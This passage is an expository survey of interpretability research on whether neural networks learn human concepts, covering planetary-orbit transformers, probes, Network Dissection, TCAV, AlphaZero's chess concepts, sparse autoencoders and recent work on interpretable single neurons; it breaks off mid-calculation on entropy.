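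Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied a network that predicted well without the concept they were looking for. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to predict them accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to output the gravitational force on a planet. According to Newton, this force is proportional to

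m₁m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the Sun and r is the distance between them. The network's forces were poor. When the team searched for a formula that fitted them, they got nonsensical laws, which differed depending on which solar systems they used.

The network therefore predicted well without using a general law of gravity. But the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every planet followed an ellipse. Johannes Kepler could describe such orbits very accurately before anyone had Newton's law. The training task required little more than Kepler's kind of description, so the network's failure to go further is weak evidence that networks cannot form a concept of force.

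*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to details of the design. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given every interval its own symbol, so the network had to learn which intervals were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it could not work out the distance r. Liu's team supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up.

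They also varied how much of the planet's past the network could use. With a long history, the network fitted an ellipse to the earlier positions and continued the curve, much as Kepler would have done. With a very short one, it came to represent forces as Newton did. Newton's laws predict a planet's motion from only its current position and velocity, which can both be estimated from two recent positions.

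Liu and colleagues call these design choices minimal. The choices are much less specific than a formula for gravity, but they include the idea that the future depends only on the immediate past. That idea is a substantial piece of physics, and the team chose it knowing what they hoped to find. The experiment is better evidence that design can favour one human theory over another than that a network would find Newton's theory unaided.

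### One picture, two networks

Two networks can produce the same output, and so get the same prediction score, but differ greatly inside. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley compared networks that draw nearly identical pictures. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked their favourite images and the software made new ones from them through random changes. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so researchers can display every neuron's activations as a picture, which makes the networks unusually easy to inspect.

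*Are UFOs Real?* (2026), a follow-up study, describes how Kumar's team compared two networks that draw the same butterfly, one from Picbreeder and one trained by gradient descent to copy the Picbreeder image. The activations in the Picbreeder network followed the butterfly's structure. Those in the trained network were asymmetric, full of fine ripples, and unrelated to the butterfly's main parts.

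Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means the network handles one thing in separate pieces, for example by computing two matching wings independently. "Entangled" means that changing one thing also disturbs others that should be unrelated. They hypothesise that gradient descent towards a fixed goal tends to produce such representations in both large and small networks.

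The butterfly example shows that a correct output does not guarantee a humanlike organisation, but it is an extreme case. Representing wings would help a network that had to draw thousands of butterflies, but it doesn't help one that draws only a single picture. The Picbreeder network was also developed differently, by people repeatedly choosing images they liked. Their choices may have favoured networks organised around parts that people recognise, which would partly explain the tidy representation.

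*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced the human visitors with AI models that can interpret images. The resulting network for a skull was much less fractured than the ones trained by gradient descent, but its parts did not correspond neatly to features such as the mouth or eyes. This partly supports the idea that the search method matters, but human choices may also matter. The AI models are not a fully independent comparison because they learned from human images and text.

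### From small networks to large ones

Successes on tasks whose rules people already understand are weak evidence of how often networks form human concepts elsewhere. Nanda and colleagues note that explaining even their one-layer network took a lot of manual work, and that larger models have many more circuits for harder tasks.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng took the Othello work as support for the claim that large language models build world models, which he connected with a form of understanding. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that Othello-GPT acquired a representation of the board and uses it for prediction, but objects that this does not show that a system could acquire new representations in unfamiliar situations. Vafa's team found a narrower limit when they trained networks on new Othello tasks that depended on the board. The networks tended to generalise according to which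 moves were legal next, not according to the board itself.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The clock method, in which small networks add numbers by rotating around a circle, did not carry over to this case, even though language models represent the months on a circle. When the team copied the relevant activations from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model usually answered February, and when they copied activations the other way, it tended to answer 14.

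The periodic features from the small networks carried over, since the model computes the intermediate sum, 14, using periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The circle of months did not do the addition, although it looked like the obvious mechanism. The intermediate sum also helps explain some of the model's mistakes. On the month questions that the model got wrong, the copied activations still produced the correct sum 63% of the time. For "twenty months after October", for example, the correct sum is 30.

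## Testing networks for named human concepts

Even when nobody knows the rules of a task, researchers can pick a human concept, such as *noun* or *stripes*, and check whether anything inside the network corresponds to it. The three best-known methods date from the 2010s.

### Linear probes

To build a probe, researchers label inputs by whether a concept applies to them. They run the inputs through a trained network without changing its weights, and record the activations of one layer. They then train a classifier, the probe, to predict the labels from those activations, and test it on new inputs. Barez and colleagues report that work with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers looked for parts of speech, sentence length and many other properties in language networks.

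A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations *a*, with weights *w*, and adds a constant *b*:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the probe has learned the weights 2 and −1 and the constant −0.5. Activations of 0.8 and 0.3 give a score of 0.8, and a positive score means the concept applies. Activations of 0.2 and 0.6 give −0.7, so the concept doesn't apply. A probe this simple can compute very little, so when it succeeds, the layer probably already contains the concept in an accessible form.

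### Matching units with outlined objects

While a probe can draw on a whole layer, *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) tested whether single units of image networks match human concepts. Each unit responds to the same pattern anywhere in the picture, so its activations form a coarse map of where that pattern appears. The team compared these maps with a large collection of pictures in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials. The collection also had labels for colours, textures and whole scenes.

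The method first finds the activation level that a unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the pictures. It enlarges each map to the size of its picture and marks the area above that level. It then compares the marked area with the labelled region for each concept:

overlap score = pixels in both areas ÷ pixels in at least one of them

Suppose a unit's marked area covers 200 pixels, the outlined lamp covers 300, and they share 60. Together they cover 200 + 300 − 60 = 440 pixels, so the score is 60 ÷ 440, or about 0.14. The real scores use totals over many pictures. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector if its score exceeds 0.04, so 20 shared pixels would have been enough in this example. They name each detector after the concept with the highest score.

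To test whether single units match human concepts more often than random mixtures of units do, the team replaced the 256 units of one layer with such mixtures. The mixtures contain the same information, and a suitably adjusted network can classify pictures from them equally well, but they matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units.

The training task also mattered. Networks trained to recognise scenes had the most detectors, including many for objects. Networks trained without human labels, for example by reassembling scrambled pictures, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors. Bau and colleagues suggest that units represent whatever the task requires. If so, the match with human concepts would be a case of convergence. But the shortage of object detectors in networks trained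 without labels suggests that human labels help to produce them, even when those labels name scenes rather than objects.

### Stripes and zebras

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, which measures whether a concept affects a particular answer. To test whether stripes matter for "zebra", researchers collect pictures of striped things and random pictures, then train a linear classifier to separate the two groups by their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples. In one test, thirty examples of a concept were enough.

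Next, they take photographs of zebras and calculate whether a tiny step in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra":

TCAV score = zebra photographs whose score would rise ÷ all zebra photographs

If the score would rise for 80 photographs out of 100, the result is 0.8. Even a random set of pictures yields some direction, so the team repeats the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures. They accept a finding only if the results differ reliably from 0.5. This check removed a false finding that dots mattered for recognizing zebras.

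The method confirmed that stripes matter when the network classifies zebras, and red when it classifies fire engines. It also found that the concept *female* was highly relevant to the class *apron*, although none of the network's labels mentioned gender.

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on a case where they could check the answer. They trained networks on captioned pictures of cabs, cucumbers and zebras, some with the wrong caption, then removed the captions to see how much each network had relied on them. TCAV's scores closely matched the results. Fifty people used saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, to judge whether the caption or the picture mattered more to a network. They were right 52% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

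TCAV comes closer than a probe to testing functional role, because it measures an effect on the network's answer. But it counts only whether the effect is positive, so a concept that raised the zebra score of every zebra image by a negligible amount would get the maximum TCAV score of 1. It also calculates the effect of a tiny step toward the concept, which may differ from the effect of removing the concept.

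### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

People labelled the training pictures for most of these image networks, so the networks could have inherited many of their concepts from people. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, learned from the rules and from games against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts in its network. The team included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion.

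The researchers took 100,000 games at random from a database of recorded chess games and removed duplicate positions. They trained each probe on 50,000 to 100,000 positions and tested it on positions they had set aside. Computer functions supplied the labels. Some came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with a human-written evaluation formula, and the researchers wrote functions for another 116 concepts. The concepts ranged from simple ones, such as whether the player is in check or still has both bishops, to complex ones, such as king safety, threats, and mobility (how freely the pieces can move).

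The team trained a separate linear probe for each concept, at each of the network's 20 blocks of layers and at many points during a million training steps. They scored probes for graded concepts by r², the share of the variation in the concept that the probe predicts. They scored probes for yes-or-no concepts by accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores 0. They also trained probes on the raw board and on the untrained network. If a probe on the trained network does better than both, the improvement must come from what the network learned.

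For many concepts, the probes did poorly until about 32,000 training steps and then improved quickly. Accuracy typically rose through the first ten blocks and then levelled off. But for one concept, whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move, accuracy kept rising through the network. McGrath and colleagues take this as evidence that the network looks ahead at least one move.

Researchers fitted a formula that predicts AlphaZero's estimate of who will win from how many more of each piece one side has. By 128,000 training steps, the fitted piece values were close to those beginners learn, about three pawns for a knight and nine for a queen. In a second formula, based on concepts from the chess engine Stockfish, material (the total value of the pieces) and space began to matter by 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility mattered only after 8,000 steps, and much more from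 32,000.

Kramnik judged games between versions of AlphaZero before seeing these results, and described a similar order. He found that AlphaZero valued pieces crudely at 16,000 training steps and soundly at 32,000. After that, he saw the biggest improvements in king safety and in judging which attacks would succeed.

The probes captured some concepts poorly. As AlphaZero improved, Stockfish's score for threats became easier to predict and then harder. After 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's score for material became less predictable from the later layers. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), a longer version of the study, also mentions concepts about pawns.

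In all 12 cases where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's overall score erred most in White's favour, Black's queen could be taken. McGrath and colleagues think this is because Stockfish's search follows exchanges of pieces to the end, so its scoring formula can ignore them, whereas AlphaZero's network has to anticipate them. A grandmaster's idea of a threat might not match Stockfish's formula either, so a poor match is weak evidence that AlphaZero lacks the human concept.

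Different training runs also led to different preferences. In the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening, Black has two main replies that many players consider equally good. Two runs gave one reply about 90% of the probability, and two more gave nearly as much to the other. Human players have also broadened their choice of first move over the centuries, while AlphaZero started with all moves about equally likely and narrowed its choice during training. So the study supports convergence on basic concepts such as the value of pieces, but not on a single way of learning or playing chess.

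Because AlphaZero was trained without human games, this is some of the best evidence that a network can develop human concepts independently. But it is mostly evidence of coactivation, and the team acknowledges that their method shows correlation, not causation. The fitted piece values are not conclusive either, since extra pieces help win games and any accurate estimate of the winner will partly track material.

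The team's own result for imbalance, a Stockfish concept that adjusts for the combination of pieces each side has, illustrates the problem. Probes could recover imbalance from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last one, and it added almost nothing to the formula that predicts AlphaZero's evaluation.

### When the probe does the work

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. For example, a probe for parts of speech might memorise that "walk" is a verb (*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, 2025). To detect this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gave every word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing in the network's training would teach it these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the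 real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

They tested probes on ELMo, a language network from 2018:

| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three do equally well on the real labels, but the larger network could have done so mostly by memorising words. Selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent something. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than one on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first probe may have been more accurate only because the first layer makes each word easier to identify.

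*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task always gives "love" the same label, although the word can be a noun or a verb in real sentences. The task therefore rewards pure memorisation and looks nothing like language.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a prompt-based method scored 74% on the random labels, only about 20 points lower than on the real ones. By that measure it was the least selective method compared, but other experiments in the same study suggested otherwise. The random labels depend only on the word's identity, which a language network has to represent anyway, so success on them may not be due to the probe alone.

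More recent work uses controls designed to test for a specific shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a language model's written reasoning will work when researchers patch them back into the model. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The team therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The main probes must be detecting more than position, but the comparison does not show what else they detect.

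A probe's failure to find a concept is also ambiguous. Linear probes for black and white discs did badly on Othello-GPT because the model represented the discs as "mine" and "theirs".

### Basketballs or orange things

Controls for memorisation do not help if the examples are misleading. Freiesleben imagines a set of pictures in which basketballs are the only orange objects. A researcher who trains a concept activation vector for *basketball* on these pictures may get one for *orange* instead. The mislabelled vector would still pass Kim's test against random pictures, because its direction is real and may well affect the network's answers.

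Kim and colleagues trained a direction on pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three closest matches were pinstripes, so the direction may have represented suits as much as executives. The researchers recommend this kind of sorting to find biases in a set of examples.

The philosopher Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, treats this as an instance of a general problem. A set of examples never fully determines a concept, because several concepts can fit the same examples. Where we see an airplane, a network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Räz links this to W. V. O. Quine's argument that pointing at things cannot settle what a word refers to. *Network Dissection* reports a real case, in which people said one unit detected windows but the automatic method labelled it as detecting a chequered texture.

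Once someone has thought of a rival description of what part of a network detects, researchers can often use new pictures to tell which description is right. A chequered tablecloth should activate a texture detector but not a window detector, and an orange traffic cone would activate a supposed basketball direction that actually responds to the colour orange.

Räz also recommends combining methods that have different weaknesses, and trusting a concept more if several of them find it. Hacking reasoned the same way about the platelet dots, which two unrelated kinds of microscope showed. But this only works if the methods don't share a source of error. A probe and a concept activation vector trained on the same orange basketballs would give the same wrong result.

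### Removing the airplane units

Freiesleben considers the evidence from *Network Dissection* weak. The best units shown have overlap scores of at most about 0.3, and he finds no justification for a threshold as low as 0.04. In ResNet, the network with the most matches, only a small fraction of units pass the threshold for any concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit, though as many as 37 units match *airplane*.

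The scores are low partly because each unit's marked area covers only about 0.5% of all positions. For a concept that covers 5% of the pixels, even a perfectly placed unit could not score much above 0.1. Bau and colleagues argue that the exact threshold matters little because changing it alters the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. This supports their comparisons between networks, but it does not show that a unit scoring 0.05 for *airplane* represents airplanes.

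A unit's overlap with a human concept also doesn't show that the network uses the unit. Ablation, which means removing units, tests this directly. Freiesleben cites a 2018 follow-up by Bolei Zhou and colleagues in which removing units had little effect on overall accuracy. Accuracy on individual classes fell by around 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben concludes that removing all 37 airplane units would probably make ResNet only slightly worse at detecting airplanes.

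That last step doesn't follow. If 37 units carry much the same information, removing one leaves 36 that still carry it, and removing all of them could have a far larger effect. In the picture-generating network that Boge discusses, the trees gradually disappeared as researchers switched off more tree units. The small effects do count against the claim that a single unit represents a concept, which is the claim Freiesleben mainly disputes. He accepts that networks may store human concepts across many units. He also cites experiments by Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos in which discouraging units from specialising in one class sometimes improved a network's performance, so a network evidently does not need a dedicated unit for each class.

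Räz accepts that networks learn relations between concepts, such as the connection between airplanes and hangars, but calls the methods for detecting concepts unreliable and notes that many concepts are spread over several neurons or layers. This is more cautious than Freiesleben suggests by listing Räz among those who find the evidence for single units compelling. Both philosophers wrote mainly about image networks of the 2010s, and 2026 studies of language models have reopened the question of single neurons.

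### Concepts nobody proposed

These methods test only for concepts named in advance, so they can miss even familiar ones. Bau and colleagues point out that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept missing from their collection. This happened in the lowest layer of one network because the collection had too few colours and textures. Among units that people could interpret in that layer, raters accepted 37% of the method's labels, compared with 82% of those written by people. In the highest layer, where object concepts are more common, the figures were 71% and 91%.

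Räz compares this to Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument in the philosophy of science, which says that the best available explanation may be false if the true one is not among the candidates. Concept activation vectors don't require a fixed list of concepts, since researchers can test any concept they have examples of, but Freiesleben notes that nobody can supply examples of a concept that no person has.

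The accuracy of most probes of AlphaZero levelled off about halfway through the network. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers either choose moves or compute features that the tested concepts don't cover. When they broke the activations into recurring patterns without naming concepts first, they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* says that studying the program through human knowledge is a bias that limits what people can discover. Probes can show that AlphaZero has many of the concepts chess players use, but they cannot measure how much of its knowledge those concepts cover.

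## Sorting a network's parts without a list of concepts

Researchers can avoid choosing concepts in advance by dividing a network into parts with some general rule, looking at what makes each part active, and only then trying to name it. If no name fits, they still know that the part exists. But they do have to decide what counts as a part. Around 2023 much of the field switched from single neurons to sparse autoencoders, and in 2026 several teams argued that it had given up on neurons too soon.

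### A neuron for cats and cars

In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied single neurons in InceptionV1, an image network from 2014. They traced how it builds a circle detector from curve detectors and a car detector from wheel and window detectors. But one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers looked for a feature the two shared and concluded there was none. The neuron became the best-known example of polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to unrelated things.

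Neurons in language models seemed harder to interpret. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports a test in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for 307,000 neurons of an older model, GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Its researchers scored the neurons of a small language model for interpretability, and the median score was 0 out of 14, which meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis about what the neuron responded to.

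The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons, A and B, and represents a car as the activations (1, 0), a cup as (0, 1), and a cat as (0.6, 0.8). Neuron A looks polysemantic because it is active for both cars and cats, although each of the three features has its own direction. A picture with both a car and a cup gives (1, 1), which is hard to tell from a strong cat signal, but this matters little if cars and cups rarely appear together. Features also interfere much less in a layer with thousands of neurons, because it has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has neurons.

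Superposition is only one possible explanation for the polysemanticity observed in neural networks. A network might represent fewer features than it has neurons and still spread each feature over several neurons. It might also store features as something other than directions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is the cause, researchers need to recover the directions. The autoencoders in CMS's triggers squeeze their input into fewer numbers. A sparse autoencoder has many more units than the layer it analyses, and each unit stands for one feature with its own direction. For any input, the autoencoder gives every feature a strength, which is zero for most of them. It then multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results to rebuild the layer's activations. In the original version, training minimises

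squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the strengths

Suppose the layer with two neurons from the earlier example has activations of 1.2 and 1.6. The autoencoder could rebuild them from a car of strength 1.2 and a cup of strength 1.6, or from a single cat of strength 2, because 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Both are exact, but the strengths add up to 2.8 for the car and cup and only 2 for the cat, so the penalty favours the cat. That would be wrong if the picture showed a car and a cup. The method assumes that few features are present at once, and its output doesn't show when that assumption is false.

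Researchers then collect the passages where each feature activates most strongly and usually ask a language model what the passages have in common. In Anthropic's small model, the median feature scored 12 out of 14 for interpretability, compared with 0 for the median neuron. Researchers found the Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet by using the same method at a much larger scale.

A good score does not show that the network learned a feature. Researchers have run sparse autoencoders on transformers whose weights were still random and found features that looked interpretable. This may be because text already has a lot of structure. The word "coffee" produces its own pattern of activations even in an untrained network, and an autoencoder can find that pattern. Some features of trained models clearly come from learning, but the usual summary scores often can't show which.

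Features also change when researchers retrain an autoencoder. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same part of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random starting weights. The autoencoders shared only about 30% of their features. If the features were the network's own units, the overlap should have been much greater. A feature that appears in every run is a better candidate for something the network uses.

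Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that an autoencoder rebuilds activations only approximately and leaves an error that nobody can interpret. That error could include a non-human concept that did not fit the autoencoder's assumptions, though it could also be mostly noise. Arora and colleagues also mention splitting, where one concept turns into several narrower features, and absorption, where a general feature fails to respond because a more specific one activates instead. For example, a bridge feature might not activate for the Golden Gate Bridge.

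### Coffee and coffins

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) judged features from Llama 3.1-8B by Freiesleben's two conditions. They used publicly available autoencoders with about 32,000 features per layer, and a language model had written a description of each feature.

One feature in layer 18 had the description "mentions of coffee and related terms", which fit fairly well. The feature became active around words for coffee in English, German and Japanese, though it missed some specialised terms, such as "ristretto". On its own, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but it continued with coffee when the team increased the feature's activation.

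Another feature, in layer 29, was described as "references to coffee" but was also active for "coffin", because it responded to "coff", a fragment the model handles as a unit. When the team gave the model the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, it normally went on to mention a coffin. With the feature turned far down, it used words such as "casket" instead. Similarly, a feature for Morocco responded to other words containing "mor", and one for exposure to hazards also responded to exposure in photography.

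Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand and say they could not test a representative sample, so we cannot tell from the study how common such errors are. The coffin example also counts more against the description than against the feature. The feature seems to meet both conditions as a detector of "coff", since it is active for that fragment and changes how the model uses it. The description probably went wrong because ordinary text mentions coffee far more often than coffins. Only an unusual passage could expose the mistake, just as a knitted slipper shows whether a classifier relies on shape or texture.

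### Back to single neurons

Neurons compared poorly with autoencoder features partly because of where they were measured. In each layer of a transformer, the neurons compute activations, which the layer then mixes into a shorter output vector. Earlier studies compared autoencoder features with single entries of that vector. Arora's team used the activations before mixing, and needed about a hundredth as many units to account for the same behaviour.

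Their main test was grammatical agreement in Llama 3.1-8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". The team ranked neurons by their estimated influence on that preference, kept the top ones, and set all the others to their average activation. With a better way of estimating influence, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly. That is roughly as few units as were needed with autoencoder features. This is good evidence that a small set of neurons can control a behaviour, but agreement is a simple behaviour, and even a small set of neurons can be hard to describe.

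In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew the interpretation of the evidence he had helped to make famous. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that InceptionV1 looked tangled because of faults in its design and weak tools for studying it. With a better design but the same size and training data, he found that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

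He also examined Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Its neurons can have positive or negative activations, and he counts each neuron's two poles separately. He estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that it also responds to foxes' pointed faces, flames, and the jets of water from fireboats. Round things such as wheels, balls and round faces lower its activation. Earlier tools missed this because they generated images to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1 had learned from many pictures of cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur appeared in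 the images.

If this is right, the neuron groups pictures across the human categories *cat* and *car*, but it does so using another human concept. Othello-GPT's "mine" and "theirs" were a similar case. The foxes and flames matter because any two things, even plums and lawnmowers, have endless properties in common, so a property shared by cats and cars proves little unless it also predicts what else the neuron responds to. A stricter test would compare the neuron's responses to pointed-faced and round-faced cats that were otherwise alike.

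According to Leiphone, Cammarata also tested what happens when a network runs short of neurons by cutting one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable, although superposition predicts that unrelated things should share neurons in such a small layer. The neurons covered broader categories than before, with one neuron for curves and rings replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles. But an early layer mostly handles simple shapes, which are easy to merge into sensible groups. Making the same cut in a layer that distinguishes hundreds of kinds of object would be a harder test.

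He attributes most of the remaining oddities to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gains new responses during training, each developing from an earlier one. One neuron began by detecting "iy", extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This explains how the responses came to share a neuron, but it does not show that they form one concept. The machine called a crane was named after the long-necked bird, and we still count them as two concepts.

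### Descriptions that predict

A description based on the examples that activate a neuron most strongly may fit only those examples. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether descriptions predict what neurons do. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many groups of neurons.

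For each piece of text, they first kept only the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in the chosen groups and set the rest to zero. This removed 92.2% of the activations but raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The model's performance therefore depends mostly on the strong activations, so it is reasonable to describe a neuron mainly by them.

AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. A second model used the descriptions in several tests:

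| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell passages that activate the neuron from random text | 95% correct |
| Predict the activations word by word, and use them in place of the real ones | Repairs 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off |
| Write new text to activate the neuron | Exceeds the strongest activation in 10 billion tokens of text |

The 95% is less impressive because random text is an easy comparison. The explanation "references to coffee" would probably score well for the feature that responds to "coff", since random passages seldom mention coffins. Predicting activations word by word is a harder test. The 73% is better evidence because it measures an effect on the model's own predictions. The team tested this only where the neurons were strongly active. They also traced which other neurons drive each neuron and which use its output. They found that most neurons have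 one role, or one that matters far more than the others, though they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

How similar two neurons look can also depend heavily on whether we compare what activates them or what they do. Each neuron in a transformer adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to a running total that later layers read. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, interpreted these vectors with the Jacobian lens, a readout of the words an activation promotes. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

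One example is a neuron in Llama 3.1-8B that is active for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John". Anyone looking only at the questions would call the neuron polysemantic, and an earlier automated description of when it is active did not mention John.

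The 1% result concerns only what a neuron contributes at one moment, so the John neuron passes even though its two uses have little in common beyond a name. Describing contributions in words also works best for those that have a word. Shone and Dunlap do have evidence that neurons play a functional role. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that adding the vectors of well-chosen neurons steers models about as well as methods that need training.

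### What counts as one job

Cammarata says the 90% estimate depends on what counts as one job. Qwen has a neuron for the Titanic that also activates more weakly for other voyages and steam engines, which could count as one job or three. Its activations that seemed unrelated often came just before the word "boat", a pattern the team's tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. In smaller samples that he examined more closely, Cammarata estimates that closer to 97% of strong activations are not arbitrary mixtures, but he warns against treating any single score as precise.

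Ignoring a neuron's weak activations could also hide a second function. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even neurons closely tied to one concept respond to others, but that different concepts tend to produce activations in ranges that overlap little. So a neuron might signal one thing when strongly active and another when moderately active. The small rise in loss after Tigges and colleagues removed the weak activations suggests that any such hidden functions matter little on average.

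inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked whether the sparsity holds beyond one model. The study covered 23 open models, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and asked how many neurons each must keep per token (a word or piece of a word) to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

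The model that Tigges's team tested also has a group of neurons that is always on, which the team left intact. Counting that group, they kept about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12% were enough. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model sorts text into groups before it reaches the neurons, but inneratom-ai has not yet checked this in the model that Tigges's team tested.

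These numbers are consistent with most neurons having one job. But a set of descriptions is still far from an explanation, since nobody could follow 286,000 contributions to a single word, however clear each one was. This helps explain the reactions in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture, and Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Cammarata agrees that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

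testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the results come from. A description that works for ordinary prose might fail for gibberish, for patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, or for prompts designed to get round its safety training. An average over ordinary text would hardly register such failures. Some of these texts may also be where a model is most likely to rely on distinctions that people do not expect.

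Neurons could be free of superposition even if it is common elsewhere in the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the running total that all the layers share, where there is more need to save space, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. Sparse autoencoders may therefore be suitable for studying the running total, and single-neuron studies for the neurons.

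### An observer without entropy

A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* suggests another reason why part of a network might look polysemantic. A researcher who has not studied much thermodynamics might examine a model and find a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what we can observe. The direction becomes more active both when the system warms up and when two different gases mix. The researcher sees no connection between these events, so they call the direction polysemantic. A physicist looking at the same network would say that the direction tracks one thing.

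The verdict depends on the observer's concepts, but that does not make every verdict equally good. The physicist can predict how strongly the direction should respond. Suppose a container holds N atoms, half of them helium and half neon, in two equal compartments at the same temperature. Removing the partition lets the gases mix. Alternatively, we could leave it in place and heat both gases from T₁ to T₂. The increases in entropy are

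mixing: N × k × ln 2

heating: (3/2) × N × k × ln(T₂ ÷ T₁)

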